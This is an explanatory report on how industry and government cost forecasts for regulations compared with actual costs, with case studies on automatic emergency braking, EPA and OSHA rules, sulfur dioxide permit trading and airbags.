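| Sensors | Add radar to 5% of vehicles; improve software on others | Includes lidar (a laser sensor), according to NHTSA; Volkswagen says night tests may need infrared cameras |
| Brakes | Existing brakes are good enough | Volkswagen says existing vacuum brakes cannot reasonably meet the rule |
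| Driver display | No head-up display needed | Includes a head-up display, according to NHTSA |

NHTSA's figure is low partly because it covers only the cost of improving automatic braking. The agency left out the rest because 20 carmakers had voluntarily put some form of automatic braking on at least 95 percent of their vehicles by the end of 2023. It also assumed each carmaker would choose the cheapest method. The $4,200 is the top of a range, and NHTSA says lidar and head-up displays, which the rule does not require, account for much of it. But even the carmakers' lowest figure would be almost nine times NHTSA's average if it applied to every vehicle.

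The carmakers also challenged NHTSA's assumption that only 5 percent of vehicles need radar. They said the agency had misread information from the parts supplier Bosch, which then sent a letter clarifying its position. NHTSA replied that the rule's benefits would still far exceed its costs even if half of all new vehicles needed radar and every vehicle needed new software. It did not defend the 5 percent figure at length.

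NHTSA's figures show roughly how large an error in the cost forecasts would matter. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report from November 2026, gives the agency's estimate of net benefits as $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. If that covers one year's new vehicles, the rule would break even at an average cost of about $400 to $490 per vehicle. It would pay for itself at $200 per vehicle but not at $4,200, and the carmakers' range does not show their average cost.

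Later tests have supported the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet. In 2024 NHTSA pointed to a car priced below the market average that had met the requirements in the agency's tests, but the carmakers replied that it had not avoided contact on every run. The agency also reported that in one test at 43 miles per hour, the share of vehicles that avoided the target every time had risen from 10 percent to 56 percent in a single model year. But in preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* quotes the agency as now seeing "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" by the deadline.

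The rule remains in force, but its future is unclear. The carmakers' alliance sued in January 2025, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court suspended the case the next month at the government's request. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The agency is still taking comments, and the 2029 deadline stands until it issues a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is settled. Safety advocates quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) call the delay unnecessary.

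The test results weaken NHTSA's assumption that most vehicles need only better software, but they do not show that compliance would cost thousands of dollars per car. Two more years of development could also lower the cost, so even a careful study of actual costs might not show which side's estimate was closer for the rule as written in 2024.

### How to tell exaggeration from ignorance

To establish that a firm deliberately exaggerated a forecast, we need evidence of what it knew when it made the forecast. The size of the error is not enough, because an honest forecaster can be wrong by a factor of four and deliberate exaggeration can add just 10 percent.

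Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of deliberate exaggeration. If a company's engineers had budgeted $12 million for compliance while its lobbyists told the agency $30 million, the difference would be hard to explain as ignorance. Statements to investors could also help, because executives have reasons not to alarm shareholders with costs they do not expect. But the two figures would have to cover the same rule and the same costs. Even then, a worst case given to regulators could differ from a most likely case given to investors without either being false.

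Researchers can also check whether a cheaper method was already on sale. If it was, the firm should have known about it. If engineers invented it only after the rule took effect, the firm more likely overestimated the cost out of ignorance. Vinyl chloride plants improved quickly in 1974, which suggests that companies could have done more than they had claimed, but doesn't show whether their managers knew it.

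Another approach is to compare forecasts by people with different interests. If ignorance is the main cause of the errors, independent engineers with the same information should be about as wrong as the industry. If exaggeration is the main cause, opponents of a rule should forecast higher costs than suppliers and other firms that expect to gain from it. In the cotton dust case, the industry's forecast was about half that of the government's contractor, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on exaggeration. For vinyl chloride, the forecast by OSHA's consultants was also far too high, which suggests ignorance. However, Ruttenberg cites two legal scholars who argue that OSHA's forecasts are too high because they rely so heavily on the industry's information. A forecast based on inflated data would be too high even if the agency's analysts were honest, so the comparison should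 use forecasters who have their own data, such as equipment suppliers.

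## What errors of analysis make official estimates miss?

Official forecasts can also be wrong when nobody is exaggerating. The cause of an error matters as much as its direction. If a rule cost less than forecast because engineers found a cheaper method, forecasts for similar rules may also be too high. But a low cost doesn't show that compliance is cheap if firms ignored the rule.

Fraas and colleagues sorted the explanations that economists have proposed into six groups:

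| Proposed cause | Examples | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's approach to estimating | Cautious or optimistic assumptions; less effort when benefits far exceed costs | Either direction |
| A long rulemaking process | Outside conditions change; firms develop cheaper methods | Either direction |
| New technology | Methods still in development cost less than those in use | Mainly too high |
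| Costs left out | Short-run adjustment; uncertain sources of pollution | Mainly too low |
| Wrong baseline | Overlooked state rules; wrong energy prices | Either direction |
| Compliance errors | The rule is less effective than expected | Either direction |

Among the 13 EPA rules studied, the most common cause of error in the estimates was a wrong baseline, which affected eight rules, followed by a failure to allow for new technology, which affected six. For most rules the error had several causes, and for nine at least part of it remains unexplained.

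### Wrong baselines and incomplete compliance

A wrong baseline can make a cost forecast too high or too low, as Harrington and colleagues note, but every baseline error in their sample made it too high. For OSHA's 1972 asbestos standard, a consultant assumed that workers were exposed to far more asbestos than they were, and so estimated about twice the true cost. Before its 1998 rule on pulp and paper mills, EPA expected nine mills to close for unrelated reasons. Eighteen closed, so fewer mills than expected had to buy equipment.

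EPA's estimate for renewable fuel relied on a single projection that wholesale gasoline would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, so replacing gasoline with ethanol would save a lot of money. The two prices stayed close together instead, and most of the expected saving did not occur.

As with the boiler filters, incomplete compliance makes forecasts of both total cost and benefits too high. OSHA's contractor expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. A later survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they had not fully complied. For lead in workplaces, OSHA expected firms to spend $150 million on equipment. By 1994 they had spent $20 million, because they relied on protective gear and hygiene instead. The air in their plants still contained more lead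 than the standard allowed. Harrington and colleagues point out that an agency can overestimate total cost because it underestimated unit cost, since more firms avoid a method that turns out to be very expensive.

Firms or drivers can also comply with a rule and achieve less than the agency expected. EPA predicted that repairs after a failed emissions test would improve a car's fuel economy by 12.6 percent, but researchers in Arizona found an improvement of 3.5 percent. The smaller fuel savings helped make the net cost per car higher than forecast.

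### Changes and corrections before a rule is final

Agencies often soften a rule between proposing it and issuing it. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve EPA rules that found cost-saving changes in all twelve. If the agency doesn't redo its estimate, the published forecast is for a stricter rule than the one firms must meet, so it looks too high. Harrington and colleagues think this mismatch is common, because officials sometimes make changes days before publication without consulting the agency's economists. But they offer only anecdotal evidence and know of no formal study.

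Governments can also tighten a rule after estimating its cost. EPA published its main CFC forecast in 1988, and later amendments to the Montreal Protocol sped up the phaseout before cheaper substitutes were ready. Hammitt thought this partly explained why EPA's forecast was too low.

Some agencies publish the most a rule could cost instead of their best guess. The EPA division that set limits for industrial wastewater did this as standard practice in the late 1990s. The wording of a law can also lead an agency to estimate a maximum. Many statutes require EPA to base a limit on technology that is already available, so it estimates the cost of that technology. But firms can usually meet the limit any way they like, and they will use EPA's technology only if they find nothing cheaper. If that technology costs $10 million per plant but half the plants find a method that costs $6 million, the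 average cost is $8 million, which is $2 million below EPA's estimate.

Public comment can push cost estimates up even if analysts are as likely to guess low as high. Firms complain about low estimates, but hardly anyone has as strong a reason to point out a high one. Suppose an agency drafts ten forecasts, five of them $50 million too high and five $50 million too low. Firms complain about the low ones, and the agency corrects four. Five forecasts are still too high and only one is too low, so the average error has gone from zero to $20 million too high.

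Errors that make a cost estimate too high may be less likely to be caught than errors that make it too low, which could explain why overestimates outnumber underestimates in most reviews. OSHA estimated that its 1987 formaldehyde standard would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year, but they spent about half that, partly because OSHA had overlooked low-formaldehyde materials that were already on sale. Harrington and colleagues think someone would probably have caught the mistake if it had made the estimate too low. Fraas and colleagues could not test this explanation with their data.

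### Methods and technologies that agencies did not foresee

EPA usually estimates the cost of particular control equipment and assumes that nothing else about a plant changes. But some paper mills cut back on bleached paper, which reduced the pollution they had to treat, and some water systems met the arsenic rule by shutting off contaminated wells or mixing in cleaner water. Choices like these help explain why firms surprised EPA in 10 of the 13 rules, or 77 percent, although the summary by Fraas and colleagues gives the share as "nearly 70 percent", which would be nine rules.

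When companies comply in a way regulators did not foresee, the cost is not always lower than forecast. A mill that changes its products avoids buying equipment but may lose sales, and the study that documented this change did not measure that loss. EPA expected railroads to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet its 1998 standards. They rebuilt only 6 percent, and may have accepted higher running costs to put off the expense of rebuilding.

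The rule on coating new cars is a clearer case of overestimation. EPA analyzed each plant separately, but carmakers chose one approach for all their plants and had their paint suppliers develop cleaner coatings, which brought economies of scale. EPA also assumed, for reasons that remain unclear, that plants would install expensive exhaust controls first, even though it knew that new coatings were the cheapest way to comply.

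Agencies usually overestimate costs when new technology emerges, because they base their estimates on methods already in use. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a, but from 1991 it replaced a CFC in most new American car air conditioners. Agencies can also expect too much of new technology. EPA expected production of ethanol from grasses and farm waste to rise from under 10 million gallons in 2011 to 4.25 billion in 2016. Production fell far short, and fuel companies had to use more expensive substitutes.

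Delay makes the effect of technology harder to judge. If industry protests hold up a rule for several years and engineers find a cheaper method in the meantime, the forecast may have been right for the original schedule. Harrington and colleagues also ask, but do not answer, why public works projects so seldom come in under budget if technical progress lowers the cost of regulation so much.

### The sulfur dioxide program

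Several of these errors affected forecasts for the sulfur dioxide program. *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits* (Ellerman, 2003) describes the program, which covered fossil-fuel power plants in the 48 contiguous states. The first phase began in 1995, and the second, which covered more plants and set tighter limits, began in 2000.

In 1997 EPA's Carol Browner testified that industry had projected a price of about $1,500 per SO2 permit and that permits were selling for less than $100. Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998) called such comparisons "apples-to-oranges" in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*. They concluded that actual costs, compared like for like, were near the low end of the initial range of estimates.

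One problem is that a permit price reflects marginal cost, not average cost. The price settles near the cost of the last ton removed, because plants that can remove another ton for less than the price of a permit do so and sell the permit, while plants that would have to spend more buy one.

Suppose a program must remove 3,000 tons of sulfur, and the agency expects three plants to remove 1,000 tons each. Plant C builds a scrubber that costs $300 a ton, with $250 going to construction and $50 to operation. Plant B then discovers a coal blend that removes sulfur for $150 a ton, and the plant could remove more than its 1,000 tons at that price.

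| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A, cleaner coal | $100 a ton | $100 a ton |
| Plant B, coal blend | $200 a ton | $150 a ton |
| Plant C, scrubber | $300 a ton | $300 a ton |
| Total cost | $600,000 | $550,000 |
| Average cost | $200 a ton | $183 a ton |
| Permit price | $300 | $150 |

The permit price is $150 because plant B would remove one more ton for that amount. Plant C's construction costs no longer affect the price, because the money is already spent. The permit price is half its forecast, but average cost is only 8 percent below its own. Someone who compared the average cost forecast of $200 with the permit price of $150 would wrongly conclude that costs were 25 percent below forecast.

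The real gap between $1,500 and $150 also mixes different forecasters and different years. Harrington and colleagues used a 1990 forecast by the consulting firm ICF as the official one. If the industry figure was also a marginal cost for the second phase, the gap divides roughly as follows:

| Marginal cost or price | Dollars per ton | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Highest industry forecast | 1,500 | |
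| Official forecast for the second phase | 564–740 | 760–936 |
| Later estimate for the second phase | 291 | 273–449 |
| Permit price in the late 1990s | 150 | 141 |

More than half of the gap is the difference between the industry's highest forecast and the official one. Savings discovered later cannot explain that part, because the official forecasters did not know about them either. The official forecast's error accounts for a fifth to a third of the gap. That share is uncertain, because the $291 was a revised forecast made before the second phase began, and a power industry research group put the figure at $276 to $498. The last $141 of the gap is the difference between a cost expected for 2010 and a price from the late 1990s, when permits were plentiful. By the end of the first phase, emissions were about 30 percent below the cap and plants had saved 11.6 million permits.

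The official forecast of marginal cost was fairly close for the first phase. ICF predicted $199 to $226 a ton, and an econometric study later estimated $180 for 1995.

Several developments made compliance cheaper than the official forecasters expected, although the evidence is better on their direction than on their size:

- **Cheaper low-sulfur coal.** Railroad deregulation left the program with fewer tons to remove, and it also made switching coal cheaper for the remaining plants. But some railroads had enough market power to charge isolated plants more, which offset part of the saving.
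- **Fuel blending.** Engineers had expected older boilers to tolerate a mixture with only 5 percent low-sulfur coal. After experiments and minor modifications, some plants could use 40 percent.
- **Better scrubbers.** Forecasters assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulfur dioxide and work about 85 percent of the time. Both figures turned out to be around 95 percent. A scrubber at a plant that ran all year would therefore remove about 90 percent of its emissions instead of about 70 percent, which lowers the construction cost per ton by roughly a fifth.
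- **Trading.** Companies traded with each other less than EPA had expected. Some plants therefore spent more to remove a ton than another company would have charged for a permit, which pushed costs up relative to the forecast. Companies did save money by banking permits and shifting cuts among their own plants.

Trading between companies does not explain why costs were below forecast. The permit system may still have helped indirectly by giving plants a reason to experiment with coal blends, since they could profit from every extra ton they removed.

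### Why costs of flexible rules are harder to forecast

Official cost estimates were too high for seven of the eight rules in the sample that used economic incentives. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the more freedom firms have over how, when and where to cut pollution, the harder it is to predict what they will do.

This uncertainty tends to make forecasts too high, because firms can choose whichever method turns out cheapest. Suppose two methods are each equally likely to cost $80 or $120 a ton, so each has an expected cost of $100. If a rule prescribes one of them, $100 is an unbiased forecast. If firms can find out both costs and then choose, they pay $120 only when both methods turn out expensive, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected cost is $90. With four such methods, it is $82.50. An agency that forecasts $100, the expected cost of any one method, will overestimate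 the cost on average, and the error grows with the number of methods.

EPA made this type of mistake with its second rule for pulp mills, when it did not consider that mills might use the option of one overall limit. An agency can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that firms will use every opportunity to save money, as EPA did with trading between power companies.

The count of seven out of eight is also weaker evidence than it looks. It includes both phases of the sulfur dioxide program, although the second had not started, and two permit markets from a single program in Southern California. Two more cases are charges for driving into the centers of Singapore and Bergen, where officials underestimated how much traffic would fall. The comparisons for the permit markets rely partly on permit prices, which can fall much further than average cost, as the three-plant example shows.

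### How agencies could improve their forecasts

Where the law favors a maximum cost estimate, Harrington and colleagues propose that agencies also publish a best estimate. In the earlier example, EPA would report both the $10 million ceiling and the $8 million it expects, so researchers could later compare the $8 million with the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues also want agencies to revise the estimate whenever they change the rule.

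Fraas and colleagues recommend more sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the cost under different assumptions. The government's energy forecasters already publish high and low price scenarios alongside their main projection, so EPA could have tested how much its renewable fuel estimate depended on the price of gasoline. Fraas and colleagues also want agencies to model how companies make decisions, to estimate costs during the first years of a rule, and to consider technologies that are close to market. Considering such technologies could have improved the arsenic estimate, since engineers were already testing a new treatment that many water systems later used. But it can also make an estimate too low, as the ethanol forecast shows.

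Some breakthroughs will remain impossible to predict, so agencies also need to measure costs after a rule takes effect. Fraas and colleagues suggest that an agency plan this when it adopts the rule. The plan would specify which costs to measure and when, what data firms must supply, and which firms or regions could serve as a comparison. For example, if a rule takes effect in some regions before others, researchers can compare the two groups during the gap. Without a plan, researchers must rely on whatever data exist, and it may be too late to find out what firms would have spent if there had been no rule. Two senators introduced a bill in 2019 to require such plans for significant rules.

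## What did airbags cost before and after they were required?

Between 1976 and 1982, carmakers, government agencies, insurers and suppliers made more than 40 forecasts of what an airbag would add to the price of a car. NHTSA later commissioned three teardown studies of cars with airbags, dated 1988, 1992 and 2000. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) gathered both sets of figures for California's air pollution agency, which was preparing greenhouse gas limits for cars.

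### From first proposal to requirement

An airbag is a fabric cushion that inflates in a fraction of a second when sensors detect a frontal crash. Federal regulators issued their first public notice about airbags in 1969. They wanted protection that worked automatically, because few people wore seat belts. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024), a report for NHTSA on its safety standards, gives the later dates. In 1977 NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic protection in the front seats of cars. It rescinded the rule in 1981, before it took effect, and the Supreme Court found the rescission "arbitrary and capricious" in 1983. In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a new rule, which applied to a tenth of cars from the 1987 model year and to every car from the 1990 model year on.

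Carmakers could meet the 1984 rule with airbags or with automatic belts, which move into place around the occupant when the door closes. In December 1991, Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all cars built from September 1997 and all light trucks built from September 1998. Nearly every 1996 car already had both airbags.

*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dates the first automatic protection standard to 1970. The 1984 rule, which Abeles and colleagues call the first of its kind, was the first to last. Carmakers and their critics therefore argued about the cost of airbags for well over a decade before many cars had them.

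### How forecasts depended on production volume

Carmakers' forecasts of airbag costs averaged $579 in 1982 dollars, while those of regulators, insurers and others averaged $266. The $579 is a simple average of 21 forecasts, 15 of them from Ford and GM. The $266 appears to leave out two of the highest outside forecasts, one for a set of three airbags at a volume of only 10,000 and one for a Jaguar. Including them would raise the average to $328.

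Both averages also mix forecasts for very different production volumes. Carmakers must spread the cost of tooling and development over the cars they sell, and suppliers can make parts more cheaply in large numbers. The effect is easiest to see where one company made several forecasts:

| Forecaster | Cars a year with airbags | 1982 dollars | 2002 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 200,000 | $828 | $1,476 |
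| Ford | 787,000 | $575 | $1,025 |
| Ford | Nearly every car | $235 | $419 |
| GM | 400,000 | $581 | $1,036 |
| GM | 750,000 | $509 | $907 |
| GM | Nearly every car | $193 | $344 |
| NHTSA | Nearly every car | $112 | $200 |

NHTSA disagreed with GM and Ford much less about the cost of an airbag than about how many cars would have one. GM's forecast for 400,000 cars was $469 above NHTSA's, but $388 of that difference disappears when GM, like NHTSA, assumes airbags on nearly every car. About five-sixths of the difference between NHTSA's forecast and Ford's forecast for 200,000 cars disappears under the same assumption.

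Carmakers had some reason to assume low volumes, because the rules under discussion let them use automatic belts instead of airbags, and they expected the belts to be cheaper. A company might well have put airbags on only a few models. But GM sold about 3.5 million cars in the United States in 1982, and Ford sold about 1.3 million. If the government had required airbags on all of them, the low-volume forecasts would not have applied.

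Higher volume probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the carmakers' forecasts. Ford's forecast was 59 percent lower for its full output than for 787,000 cars, though its full output was less than twice that number. Airbag suppliers told Congress in 1979 that most of the savings would come at much lower volumes. They said that, compared with a run of 13,000 units, a driver airbag and its inflator would cost 62 percent less at 100,000 units and 75 percent less at 900,000. Sensors and diagnostic parts would cost only 24 percent less even at 900,000.

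### Markups and the "Outrageous Air Bag Costs" memo

Another difference was the markup for overhead, dealers' margins and profit. In July 1979 an official at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, wrote an internal memo with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs". It listed the confidential figures for what Ford and GM expected to pay for each airbag system beside what they said buyers would pay. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, gave the memo to the press.

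| Company and volume | Company's cost | Price to buyer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 400,000 | $221 | $581 | 2.6 |
| GM, 750,000 | $195 | $509 | 2.6 |
| GM, 3.5 million | $96 | $206 | 2.1 |
| Ford, 200,000 | $300 | $825 | 2.8 |
| Ford, 787,000 | $213 | $575 | 2.7 |
| Ford, 885,000 | $101 | $268 | 2.7 |

In its teardown studies, NHTSA multiplies a carmaker's cost by about 2.0 to estimate the price. At that rate, GM's $221 cost would have meant a price of about $444 instead of $581. GM also used a lower markup for 3.5 million cars than for 400,000. With the higher markup, its forecast for 3.5 million cars would have been about $250 instead of $206.

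These comparisons are rough, partly because the memo does not explain what the companies' markups covered. They may differ from NHTSA's 2.0 partly because they were defined differently. The rows also use dollars of different years. Ford's cost for 885,000 cars is in 1976 dollars and its cost for 787,000 cars is in 1982 dollars, so inflation explains part of the apparent doubling. The memo gives GM's $581 in 1979 dollars, while Abeles and colleagues list the same number in 1982 dollars. If the memo is right, GM's low-volume forecast was more than $581 in 1982 dollars.

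John DeLorean, a former GM executive turned consultant, accused the company of using an unusual method to calculate the cost of airbags because it opposed the rule. Using what he said was GM's normal method, he estimated a cost of $135 to $167 in 1982 dollars, roughly 40 to 50 percent of GM's 1976 forecast of $329. His estimates were close to the government's and lower than those of some insurers that supported airbags.

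Abeles and colleagues agree that carmakers sometimes raised their forecasts on purpose, by assuming low volumes and unusual amortization schedules, which determine how a one-time cost is spread over the cars that share it. If tooling for an airbag costs $60 million and a company sells 400,000 cars a year with one, recovering the money in one year adds $150 to each car, but recovering it over five years adds only $30. Neither schedule is false, so the best sign of deliberate exaggeration is a company that uses a short one for a rule it opposes and a long one for everything else. DeLorean's claim is better evidence than an outsider's because he knew GM's methods from the inside, but it is still one man's account.

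### What buyers paid for optional airbags

GM had already sold airbags by then. In the 1974 to 1976 model years it offered them for the driver and front passenger on some large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs, for $225 to $315 in the dollars of the time. GM had expected to sell 300,000 or more and had tooled up to make over 100,000, but it sold a little over 10,000. Dealers partly blamed the price. DeLorean argued that GM's usual method would have produced a price of about $100, though at such low sales GM was losing a lot of money even at the higher price. GM also did little to market the option, and no rule required its competitors to offer airbags.

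Mercedes-Benz brought airbags back to the American market with its 1984 models, at $800 to $900 for the driver's side. Ford followed in 1987 with a driver airbag for the Tempo and its twin, the Mercury Topaz, two of its least expensive cars. Bought alone, it cost $622 to $815, and Ford reportedly lost money even at the higher price. In a package with air conditioning and an automatic transmission, it cost about $300. GM charged $850 for a driver airbag on the 1988 Oldsmobile Eighty-Eight, but also sold it in packages at a net price of $300.

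A few years later, buyers had begun to want airbags, so companies could charge more than cost for them. Nissan charged $500 for a driver airbag on a 1991 sports car, Saturn $625 in 1992, and Subaru $800. The 1992 teardowns of four cars with only a driver airbag estimated its cost to buyers at $226 to $308. An option's price can be well below cost when a company is trying to create demand, and well above cost once buyers want the option.

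No rule required airbags in Britain, but prices fell there too. Mercedes-Benz cut the price of its airbag option from £1,433 to £750 in 1991, either to match other luxury brands or because its costs had fallen. But this does not show that airbags would have become cheap without American regulation, because the United States was by far the largest market for them at the time.

### What the teardown studies found

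The clearest comparison of actual costs is between three Fords. All the figures are for a driver airbag only, in 2002 dollars, and include a standard markup to estimate what buyers would pay:

| Car | Assumed cars a year | Cost of driver airbag |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo, late 1980s | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Tempo, late 1980s | 350,000 | $391 |
| Crown Victoria, 1992 | 300,000 | $251 |
| Taurus, 2000 | 250,000 | about $180 |

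The cost fell by $1,053 from the first row to the last. Four-fifths of that is the difference between the two estimates for the Tempo, which are for the same airbag at the same date and differ only in how many are assumed to be made each year. The cost later fell another 54 percent, from $391 to $180, even though the assumed volume also fell. About two-thirds of this later fall came by 1992. Engineers had simplified the design, suppliers had gained experience, and competition had become intense.

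The engineers assumed these production volumes rather than observing them. Ford sold only 13,471 of its 1988 models with airbags, so each airbag probably cost the company more than the estimate for a volume of 25,000. That estimate, $815 in the dollars of the time, exactly matches the highest price Ford charged for the option, so the two figures may not be independent. The $180 estimate for a 2000 Taurus airbag was probably too high, because Ford sold about 382,000 Tauruses that year and put similar airbags in nearly 1.7 million cars and 2.5 million light trucks.

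For the same reason, the fall from $391 to $180 does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of volume. Even if an engineer assumes that a carmaker builds 250,000 cars, the sensors in those cars may come from a supplier that makes millions. In 1992, one estimate put the cost of a new type of tiny silicon sensor at $5 to $6 in large volumes. Two years later, Siemens developed an electronic sensor that cost $2.50 to $3.00 to make.

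Airbag costs fell similarly in luxury cars, though the figures come from different companies. A driver airbag for the Mercedes-Benz 190E cost $670 at a production volume of 150,000 cars and $492 at 350,000. Airbags of about the same complexity for two 1998 BMWs cost $240 and $251 at 250,000.

### One airbag or two?

By 1992 some Fords had a second airbag, for the front passenger. The teardowns priced the parts separately, which shows where the savings came from. These figures are in 2000 dollars, within about 5 percent of 2002 dollars:

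| Part | Tempo, 1987 (driver only) | Crown Victoria, 1992 (both) | Taurus, 2000 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit | $43 | $36 | $96, including sensors |
| Crash sensors | $48 | $14 | |
| Wiring | $38 | $27 | none |
| Driver airbag and inflator | $173 | $74 | $81 |
| Passenger airbag and inflator | | $129 | $103 |
| Cable coil in the steering column | | $18 | $3 |
| Other parts, such as knee padding | $90 | $83 | $30 |
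| Total | $391 | $380 | $314 |

Two airbags in 1992 cost slightly less than one in 1987. The total cost fell 20 percent between 1987 and 2000, even though the 2000 total included a second airbag. The cost of the driver airbag and inflator fell by more than half in the first five years, then rose slightly. The combined cost of the control unit and sensors fell from $91 to $50, then rose to $96 as the electronics performed more functions. Airbags were more reliable in 2000 than in 1987, and nobody has estimated what the older design would have cost to make in 2000.

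A representative of Takata, a large airbag supplier, told Abeles and colleagues that the cost of making a standard module (the inflator, airbag and cover) had fallen more steeply, from over $200 to under $50 in fifteen years, because of higher volumes and better inflators. Dividing the Taurus figure of $81 by NHTSA's markup of about 2.0 gives $40, which fits Takata's later cost fairly well. The same calculation for the Tempo gives only $86, far below Takata's starting cost. But the Tempo estimate assumes 350,000 cars a year, and suppliers in the late 1980s were making far fewer airbags for any one model.

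### How automatic belts kept volumes low

In the 1988 model year, only about 220,000 of the roughly 10 million new cars sold in the United States had a driver airbag, and more than half of those were European luxury cars. Most companies met the 1984 rule with automatic belts. According to Simons, 6.6 percent of new cars had automatic belts in 1987 and 41.1 percent had them in 1991.

Automatic belts made sense for each company. Teardown studies put the most expensive type, a motorized belt, at about $230 a seat in 2019 dollars, compared with $44 for the ordinary belt it replaced. For two front seats, the difference is about $370, or roughly $260 in 2002 dollars. A simpler design from the early 1990s added less than $50 a car in 2019 dollars. Adding an airbag to the Tempo cost nearly five times as much as replacing two ordinary belts with motorized ones at 25,000 cars a year, but only one and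 a half times as much at 350,000. Belts were therefore much cheaper for a company that planned to sell only a few airbags, and airbags stayed expensive as long as most companies chose belts for that reason.

The 1984 rule tried to encourage airbags. During the phase-in, it gave companies extra credit for each car that had one. It also let cars with a driver airbag keep an ordinary belt for the front passenger, a temporary exception that was later extended to September 1993. Dole did not require airbags outright because she thought they were unlikely to be as cost-effective as automatic belts, feared a public backlash and did not want to discourage other inventions. She also expected competition, pride and the risk of lawsuits to keep companies from just choosing the cheapest system.

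She was partly right about competition. Drivers disliked automatic belts, and Chrysler decided to make airbags standard equipment. Detroit's three big automakers sold a little over 400,000 vehicles with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Japanese companies had mostly chosen automatic belts, but by the 1992 model year 54 percent of their cars sold in the United States had airbags, a slightly higher share than for American cars. Albaum concludes that airbags beat automatic belts because customers thought they were safer. He discloses that he had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag requirements and a board member of the institute that published his book. But the sales figures support his conclusion, since airbags spread well before Congress required them.

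Abeles and colleagues argue that requiring airbags from the start would have lowered both forecast and actual costs, because companies would have planned for high volumes and concentrated on one technology. The Tempo figures support the point about volume. But an earlier requirement would also have put the first designs into millions of cars before anyone knew how often they would injure children.

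### Whose forecasts were closest?

Abeles and colleagues conclude that carmakers' forecasts were too high, that those of government and advocacy groups were often too low, and that NHTSA's were reasonably accurate. The actual costs most clearly support the conclusion about carmakers. GM forecast $1,036 in 2002 dollars at 400,000 cars a year. The teardown estimates were $391 for the Tempo's single airbag at 350,000 cars a year and about $400 for the Crown Victoria's two at 300,000. Ford's forecast of $1,476 at 200,000 cars a year was higher than the estimate for the Tempo at 25,000. Low volume therefore doesn't explain why the forecasts were so high, although the carmakers were pricing designs from about ten years earlier.

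The carmakers' forecasts for airbags in nearly every car were much more accurate. The two airbags in the 2000 Taurus cost about $330 in 2002 dollars. GM had forecast $344 and Ford $419. By that measure, NHTSA's forecast of $200 was too low. But if the forecasts were for a driver airbag only, which cost about $180 in the Taurus, NHTSA's was close and GM's was nearly twice the actual cost.

It is often unclear which airbags a forecast covered. The 1977 rule applied to both front seats, but Abeles and colleagues describe the highest industry figures as the cost of a driver airbag alone. In 1981 the Department of Transportation did specify two airbags, estimating that the pair would cost $611 in 2002 dollars if installed in a million cars a year. That was about 50 percent more than the pair in the 1992 Crown Victoria cost. The government's forecasts were therefore closer to the actual cost than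 the carmakers' headline figures, but some were too high and others too low.

How accurate the advocates' forecasts look also depends on the date. The insurer Allstate forecast $267 in 2002 dollars, which was close to the cost of a driver airbag in 1992, but only about two-thirds of the cost of a pair and far below the cost of the few airbags that Ford sold in the late 1980s. Someone who bought one of the first cars with an airbag could fairly have said that the advocates were wrong, even though later buyers paid roughly what the advocates had forecast.

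### Benefits, repairs and deaths

Airbags became much cheaper, but they saved fewer lives than regulators had expected. In *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002) put NHTSA's 1984 assumptions into a cost-effectiveness model from 1997 and compared the result with one based on crash data and teardown costs. Airbags were less cost-effective than the 1984 assumptions implied. The three largest errors were all in the estimates of benefits. NHTSA had overestimated how well airbags work and how many people would die or be injured without them, and underestimated how many people would wear seat belts.

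An invented example shows how a safety feature can be cheaper than forecast and still a worse bargain:

| For one million cars | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per car | $500 | $300 |
| Total cost | $500 million | $300 million |
| Deaths without airbags | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Share of deaths prevented | 30% | 12% |
| Lives saved | 600 | 192 |
| Cost per life saved | $0.83 million | $1.56 million |

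Airbags cost 40 percent less per car than forecast, but almost twice as much per life saved. Thompson and colleagues still considered them a reasonable investment, and urged researchers to check forecasts of benefits as well as costs.

The shares in the example are close to real ones. *Airbag benefits, airbag costs* (Evans, 2004) reports that NHTSA assumed in 1977 that airbags would reduce an unbelted occupant's risk of death by 40 percent, and in 1984 by 20 to 40 percent. Two studies of many real crashes, from 2001 and 2002, found reductions of 12 and 8 percent for all drivers. For unbelted drivers alone, they found 14 and 9 percent, so the increase in seat belt use does not explain why the reductions were smaller than NHTSA had assumed.

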